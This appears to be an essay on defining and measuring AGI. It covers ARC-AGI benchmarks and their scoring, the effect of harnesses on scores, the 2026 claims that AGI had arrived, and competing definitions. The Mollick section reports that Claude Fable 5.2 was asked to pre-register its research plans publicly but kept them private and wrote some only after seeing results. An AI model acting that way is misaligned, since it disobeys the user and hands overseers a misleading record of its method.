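The AI researcher François Chollet took this approach in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. According to ARC Prize, a foundation he later co-founded, Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, experience and the difficulty of generalizing.

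Rosa and Erik reach the same level of Spanish, Rosa after 300 hours of lessons and Erik after 600. Rosa grew up speaking Portuguese, so the difference in hours doesn't show that she learns twice as efficiently. Her Portuguese is a *prior*, something she started with, and the lessons are her *experience*. The difficulty of generalizing is how far the test goes beyond the lessons. For example, talking to a stranger on a train requires more generalization than reciting a dialogue from the textbook.

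By this definition, Deep Blue had enormous skill and almost no intelligence, because its programmers supplied the skill. ARC Prize warns that developers with unlimited training data can also "buy" skill, which hides how well their system generalizes.

Chollet still has to choose which class of tasks is in scope. His formal definition also uses algorithmic information theory, which includes Kolmogorov complexity, so exact scores can't be computed here either. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his work, one speaker doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but grants that it is one sign of intelligence. The doubt is reasonable, because a doctor of 70 may learn new procedures slowly and still be the best diagnostician in her hospital, and many people would call her intelligent for that.

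### Adapting with limited resources

Wang also makes learning essential. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) quotes his definition, which counts a system as intelligent if it can adjust to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system never knows everything it needs to, and doesn't have the time or memory to work it all out.

Xu loosens "insufficient" to "limited", so that ordinary machine learning counts as intelligent. For *general* intelligence, he adds that the environment must be open, meaning it may change fundamentally and nobody has listed the problems in advance. Limited knowledge and resources will be insufficient there, so Xu considers this definition almost equivalent to Wang's. He also requires the system to follow "certain principles", which he deliberately leaves vague because researchers disagree about them.

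Under these definitions, a calculator is not intelligent, however hard the sums it does, but a microbe may be if it can learn. Xu thinks a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence only while it is training. AIXI would not qualify because it needs unlimited computing power, and a big switch statement would not because it never adapts.

Xu says a system adapts if its performance, as judged by "certain metrics", tends to improve in a fairly stable environment. This definition is not operational because he doesn't specify the metrics or how much improvement is enough. Chollet went further and designed a test.

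### From puzzles to games

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of colored-grid puzzles. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers should not help. In 2020, the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025.

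The foundation suspects that practice explains part of this progress. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper, describes how a developer could ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct ones. After millions of these puzzles, few new ones would be very different from those the model had practiced on. The foundation also found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta, the colors they stand for in ARC-AGI, although its instructions mentioned neither the colors nor the test. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much they helped.

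For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation hired game developers to build 135 simple video games. On each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and chooses one action, and the game doesn't change until it does. Depending on the game, the available actions may include up to five keys, an undo command and selecting a cell.

The agent isn't told what the keys do or what it has to achieve, whereas a student at an online university knows that she is supposed to get good grades. At release, its instructions were only that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. The agent has to press a few keys, notice what moves, guess what would count as winning, and plan how to get there.

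Each game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers tried to ensure that random key presses would solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though some introductory levels are easier.

They also tried to give people and machines the same priors. Players need to understand that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no words or numbers, no pictures of keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go".

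To keep the games different from one another, the designers considered whether one program could solve two of them. If it could, and was no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. For example, two games that each have a 400-line solution would fail this test if a single 400-line program could solve both. The test makes it harder to solve the games with a big switch statement, which would need a largely separate routine for almost every game.

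Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing companies' models and another 55 for its competition. These hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying people's moves, to show how little a score on them proves.

Keeping some games secret makes it harder to prepare for them, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the official tests. *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar environments, covers only the public games because the others are not available for general academic use.

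### How the scoring works

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person solved them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

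The score compares the agent's number of actions on each level with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. The examiner divides the baseline by the agent's count and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An agent that uses fewer actions than the baseline can score a little more than 100% on that level.

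Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on every level, and an agent completes the first three levels in 20, 25 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 64%, 25%, 0% and 0%, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or about 20%.

These rules affect comparisons between models. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at release with 0.37%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%, when the baseline was the second-best human player. By April, the foundation had switched to the median and reported 0.50% for Opus 4.6 and 0.40% for Gemini, putting Opus 4.6 ahead.

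Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason at great length before pressing a key and get the same score as one that presses it immediately. The score therefore leaves out most of the limits that Wang and Xu care about.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

| Model | Date of result (2026) | Interface | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March, rescored in April | ARC Prize's | 0.50% |
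| Claude Opus 5 | July | ARC Prize's | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | ARC Prize's | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider's adapter | 99.9% |

The July result comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the two for Astra from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The first two rows are not strictly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced new instructions that explicitly invited models to carry notes between turns. The foundation did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000. But Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with the new instructions, so they can't account for most of the rise to 30%.

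Squaring makes progress look faster than it is. If an agent used to take five times as many actions as the baseline and now matches it, the agent has become five times as efficient, but its score on that level has risen 25-fold, from 4% to 100%.

### The interface is part of the environment

The last two rows of the table show the same model on the same 55 games. Only the harness and the amount of reasoning differ, and the amount of reasoning can't explain the gap.

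OpenAI had already shown in July how much a harness could matter. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. After every move, that harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 grids.

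OpenAI then kept the reasoning between moves and replaced the cutoff with *compaction*, which summarizes older parts of the conversation. The score rose to 38.3%. Comparing one model with itself on the same games is a fair way to measure the effect of the harness, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores and public games are poor evidence of general ability.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. In September, ARC Prize began reporting results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets every model keep whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations, as the provider intended.

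| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did much better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. On the Standard harness, Astra also scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

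A definition that requires success in "unfamiliar games" therefore also has to specify the interface. We can count the harness as part of the environment, so that the same model was tested in two environments, or as part of the agent, so that two agents were tested in the same environment. Either way, the scores of 62.7% and 99.9% each measure the model together with a harness.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players remember their recent thoughts. With the Standard harness, Astra is more like someone with amnesia who relies on a diary. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with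 that harness.

Other companies have since claimed near-perfect results with older models. The Strands Agents project, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, reported a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 with a harness that lets the model search a log of the game and write its own programs. Such claims are weak evidence of general ability unless they are officially verified on hidden games. In the foundation's early tests, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

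### Learning or practice?

Astra's result is much harder to explain by tricks for particular games, because it succeeded on nearly all 55 hidden ones. But developers could train a model on thousands of homemade games in the same format. The foundation released three preview games in July 2025, more than a year before it tested Astra. The foundation tries to discount such preparation in its official scores, but it can't inspect the models' training because it accesses them through their developers' servers.

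There is good evidence that Astra learns the rules of each game as it plays. With the adapter at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It also wrote compact notes in its own notation, recording details such as the turn, its position, which way it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. In another setup, where it could write and run code, Astra encountered a maze with guards. It wrote a program to find its way through, then one for combat, then one to predict the guards' patrols.

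This doesn't show how Astra became so good at working out rules. Chollet's definition takes a system's earlier experience into account, while the score depends only on its actions in the game. If one model has practiced on a million similar games and another on none, and both finish a level in 20 actions, they get the same score, even though the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. ARC-AGI-3 reduces this problem by making the games unusual, but it doesn't measure how much relevant practice a system has had. People also bring experience to the games, and some have played video games for years.

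Examiners could separate learning from practice by changing the format. They could use hexagonal cells, add sounds that affect play, or let the game continue while the player thinks, then compare how much people's scores and Astra's fell. A much larger drop for Astra would suggest that it had learned the original format rather than how to learn. This test would be close to the maze test that Tintner proposed in 2007.

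Astra's mixed results on the routine work of Epoch AI's staff are another reason for caution, because that work evidently requires abilities the games do not test.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI

In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, however. It calls the result meaningful progress, but points out that the games have a narrow format, predictable rules and fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

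This is consistent with its definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test only a small part of that ability because they leave out language and cultural knowledge, so that no player has an unfair advantage. They can't test whether a system could learn Spanish or nursing as quickly as a person.

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not settle whether a system is AGI, so the test is not an operational definition of the term. A low score can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol's, for example, was due in large part to the harness. The foundation describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as a moving target and makes a new test when systems catch up. It is now considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and produce open-ended innovations. Most people could not do much of either in a 20-minute session, so keeping the next test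 easy for humans may be difficult.

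## The 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to doing so. He ended the press briefing for the model's launch on September 3, 2026, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Neither man said which tasks an AGI has to be able to do, or in what settings.

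### Brockman and Huang

Brockman's claim varied with the occasion. At the briefing, he said that people would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and "I think it might be about this model", as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that when reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. But in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." OpenAI's launch page does not claim that AGI has arrived, and days earlier the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

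Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI" (The Next Web, 2026). Huang agreed and added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He benefits if people believe that his chips produce AGI. He could still be right, but the number of chips only shows how much computing went into the model, not how good it is.

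It was also his second announcement of the year. In March he had said that AGI "has already been achieved" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). According to TechSpot, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw then. If AGI already existed in March, it can't have arrived with a model that came out in September. Perhaps he first meant an agent that runs errands online and later meant something more demanding. He named no class of tasks either time, so we can't tell whether he contradicted himself.

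The claims also had few consequences. OpenAI and Microsoft had removed the AGI clause from their contract in April, so Brockman's statements about AGI didn't put Microsoft's rights in doubt. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) wrote that the market didn't care.

### The critics' definitions

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang had indeed not defined AGI, but the people who disputed the claims did not agree on a definition either.

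Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities". He promised to eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. He is probably right that it hasn't matched them all, because "all" is a strict standard. People who can't recognize faces or carry a tune would fail it too. If a system had a 99.9% chance of managing each of 1,000 separate abilities, and the chances were independent, it would manage all of them only 37% of the time.

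OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to outperform people at "most" economically valuable work, so a few childish mistakes would not disqualify a system. It also requires autonomy. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* argues that Astra is more autonomous than any earlier OpenAI model because, given a goal, it can fill in forms, update records and install software largely on its own. But that doesn't establish that it outperforms people at most paid work, much of which is physical.

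In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a February reply to an earlier claim that AGI had arrived, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that such claims redefine the term. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for many years before some people weakened it, for instance by equating AGI with economically useful work.

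That history is too simple, because Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about usefulness in industry and war, and Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005. Nobody can use the older phrase "a wide range of environments" to show that Astra falls short without first saying which environments it covers. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors make a stronger point when they warn that developers can often game well-known benchmarks, although this is harder with ARC-AGI-3's hidden games.

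The research firm Forrester took the opposite side. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains that independent critics keep changing the standard for AGI. Forrester analysts Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri count Astra as an early form of AGI under three criteria: learning, collaboration and building tools. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, they also accept that Astra retains what it learns only within a single session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision. Forrester at least states its criteria, so readers who find them too lenient can say which one should be stricter.

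### The AGI Society's comparison

The most systematic response, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), appeared on September 10. The society runs a conference and a journal for AGI researchers, and Goertzel and Hutter help to steer the conference. The paper points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, test or threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. The society therefore compared Astra with many of the proposed tests.

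According to Diario TI, the comparison separates four situations: abilities with direct results for Astra, those with results for earlier systems, those with only an estimate, and those for which the society found no comparable evidence. The society concluded that the published evidence does not yet justify saying that Astra has achieved AGI. This is a weaker and more defensible claim than saying that Astra is not an AGI, because missing evidence for an ability does not show that Astra lacks it.

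The Turing test belongs to the second group. The society's entry for Astra is "Prior GPT evidence", meaning the results come from earlier OpenAI models. A newer model can probably hold a conversation at least as well as an older one, but passing the test also requires pretending to be human, so a model would fail if its company had trained it always to admit that it is a machine.

The society's entry is the same for the Lovelace Test, in which a system has to produce something its designers cannot account for through its design. The test dates from a time when people wrote most AI programs by hand and could usually trace what a program did. A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and its developers often can't explain why it wrote a particular sentence. Depending on how strictly we read "account for", such a model might pass with almost anything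 it writes.

The results closest to Nilsson's employment test come from tests of computer work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, 59.3% on a set of office tasks called Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which involves automating workflows with several steps. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1% on AutomationBench. We can't tell from these scores how Astra compares with an office worker without knowing what an office worker would score on the same tests.

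The robot student test and the coffee test both require a body. Astra's published results, as the society summarizes them, cover reasoning, browsing, computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. None of these requires a robot to find a lecture hall or a stranger's kitchen, so the results don't show whether Astra would pass either test.

Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had also proposed ten very different tasks, and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Forrester objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI. That would be a serious flaw if the tasks defined AGI, but Marcus and Brundage offered them as evidence, and a system that completed only five might still be an AGI. Similarly, finishing a marathon in under three hours is strong evidence that a woman is fit, but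 most fit women can't do it.

### Which system gets the credit?

Within days of the two claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If it survives independent scrutiny, it would settle one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The AGI Society notes that the proof came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra, and that Astra only helped to formalize and verify it. Several systems may together have abilities that no single one of them has.

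This is the big switch statement problem on the scale of a company. OpenAI's models together can do more than Astra can. If OpenAI sold a product that passed each problem to the model best suited to it, it would be fair to test that product as a single agent, but Brockman and Huang were talking about Astra.

Even the name "Astra" is ambiguous, because the model's abilities depend on the version and the setup. OpenAI reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing programs that exploit security flaws, but the version it released to the public refuses some advanced requests of that kind. Astra might therefore pass a test in OpenAI's laboratory that it would fail when a customer ran it. According to Diario TI, OpenAI also warns that its results may differ from what people see in ChatGPT because the instructions and tools are different. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending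 on the harness. Anyone who claims that a model qualifies as AGI therefore has to say which version they mean and what tools it had.

### Ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a much more exact standard almost a year before Astra's launch. It defines an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors.

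Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to decide what belongs in "cognitive versatility". Psychologists developed the theory by studying which test results go together. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, for example, so both tests probably draw on the same broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory's list into ten abilities worth 10 points each, and divide each into narrower ones. Mathematics, for instance, consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. The examiner sets tasks for every narrow ability and adds up the points. There is no fixed set of questions, so developers can't train a model on it, although two examiners might choose tasks of different difficulty.

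| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, which includes remembering a story after a delay and continuing to follow a user's corrections. Few people have abilities this uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities separately because a weakness might otherwise be masked by the way a system compensates for it, as when a person with a bad memory relies on a notebook.

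Legg and Hutter count only success, so they would not object to a system that relies on notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would want to know what the system remembers without them. The difference matters for Astra, which kept notes as it played ARC-AGI-3. Any success those notes helped it achieve counts fully toward its score in the games.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose to give each ability 10 points to emphasize breadth, but other weights are possible. If we thought academic skills mattered most, we could give 20% each to the first four abilities in the table and divide the remaining 20% equally among the other six. GPT-5's total would then rise from 57% to 79%. If we instead gave 20% to each of the three kinds of memory and divided the remaining 40% equally among the other seven abilities, it would fall to 44%. Because the total depends so much on the weights, it is misleading to read the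 score as "57% of the way to AGI".

The weights don't affect the verdict, though, as long as none of them is zero, because a system counts as an AGI only if it scores 100%, which requires full marks in everything. The definition therefore avoids the dispute over weights that Goertzel's formula raised, but it makes every ability on the list compulsory. A deaf professor of history would lose most of the points for hearing and speech, so she would not reach 100%, though nobody doubts her general intelligence. It is hard to see why an equally capable deaf machine should not count as an AGI.

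The paper was published before Astra and doesn't score it. Forrester's analysts say that Astra's learning lasts only for a session. If they are right, Astra would lose at least some of the points for long-term memory and would fail however well it did on the rest.

### Intellectual work at a computer

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, asked the same question about a different model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and answered "almost". In his newsletter One Useful Thing, he counts a system as an AGI if it is "as good as most human experts" at most of the intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He explicitly excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

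Mollick had early access to Fable and gave it hard problems. It did best with a tiny programmable keyboard. As far as he could find, there were no public instructions for programming the keyboard, so Fable read the code of the two apps that control it. Fable worked out how to light the keys and read the joystick, and wrote six playable games on the first attempt.

Mollick also told Fable to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, and estimated its own chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick, who evaluates business plans for a living, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced this work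 by the end of a semester. But he stopped before the business opened, so he didn't find out how well Fable could run it.

The academic research was more mixed. Fable chose a question about the cost of registering a company, found the data and wrote the analysis. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about as much when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students, but it was too long to publish. It ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked Fable to register its plans publicly in advance, but it kept them inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

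Whether Fable passed this part depends on what counts as a task. If the whole paper is one task, Fable failed, because no journal would publish the result. If choosing the question, finding the data, doing the analysis, registering the plan and writing it up are separate tasks, Fable arguably managed three of the five, which is "most". Mollick's verdict of "almost" comes from weaknesses within tasks that the model otherwise does well, and his definition has no rule for counting those.

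Mollick chose the tasks and judged the results himself, knowing which model had produced them, and he says that no human has fully checked the research. He also helped by pointing out problems that Fable had missed. When he asked for an enjoyable version of a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, Fable first built what he called "a brutal slog", and then a children's game with bells. It fixed each problem within minutes of his pointing it out. Epoch AI's assessment that month was less favorable, since Fable 5.2 did not meet its standard for employees.

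### Adding a body

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. Mollick also leaves them out. A robot benchmark released on November 25 gives some idea of how models score when physical skills are included. Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, and gave each model five practice runs per task. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first with 71.0.

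All nine models steered the robot around a warehouse perfectly. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put a total of five dishes in the rack. Most of the difficulty was in grasping objects. The scores include partial credit for unfinished chores, and would be much lower if only finished chores counted.

The controls may explain some of the poor performance. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts. After researchers let the same model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' worry about confusing a system's cognitive ability with the quality of its motors, although poor controls still limit what a robot can do in practice.

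The choice of tasks also affected a ranking on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks. Astra was briefly the best model on it, ahead of models built specially for robots. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, an article in the newsletter Understanding Robots, looked at the individual results and found that Astra struggled with precise movements but excelled at tasks that need some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. With a couple more tasks that need precise movements, Astra might not have ranked first. For example, suppose Astra averages 60 on the 42 tasks and a specialized model averages 57. If two tasks are added on which Astra scores 0 and the specialized model scores 80, the specialized model wins by 58.0 to 57.3.

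### Astra under different scopes

| Standard | What it covers | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar grid games | Matches people if the harness keeps its reasoning |
| Forrester | Learning, collaboration and building tools, with supervision | Passes, according to Forrester |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities of an educated adult | Fails if it can't learn between sessions |
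| Simulated household chores | Laundry and dishes, among others | Fails at the laundry |
| Mollick | Intellectual tasks on a computer | Not judged: his "almost" was for Fable 5.2 |
| Turing test | Typed conversation | Evidence from earlier GPT models |
| Robot student test | A degree on a campus | Not covered by the published results |

Huang could have cited the first two rows and Marcus the next two without either disputing the other's evidence. They would have disagreed only about which row to call AGI.

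The last three rows could change without any improvement in the model. For a Turing test, somebody has to recruit judges and human participants. For Mollick's standard, experts in several fields have to set Astra some of their own work and mark it without knowing who did it. The robot student test would take far more money and time, because it needs a robot, a willing university and probably several years, by which time OpenAI may have stopped offering the model. Goertzel's online version of 2007 would be much cheaper.
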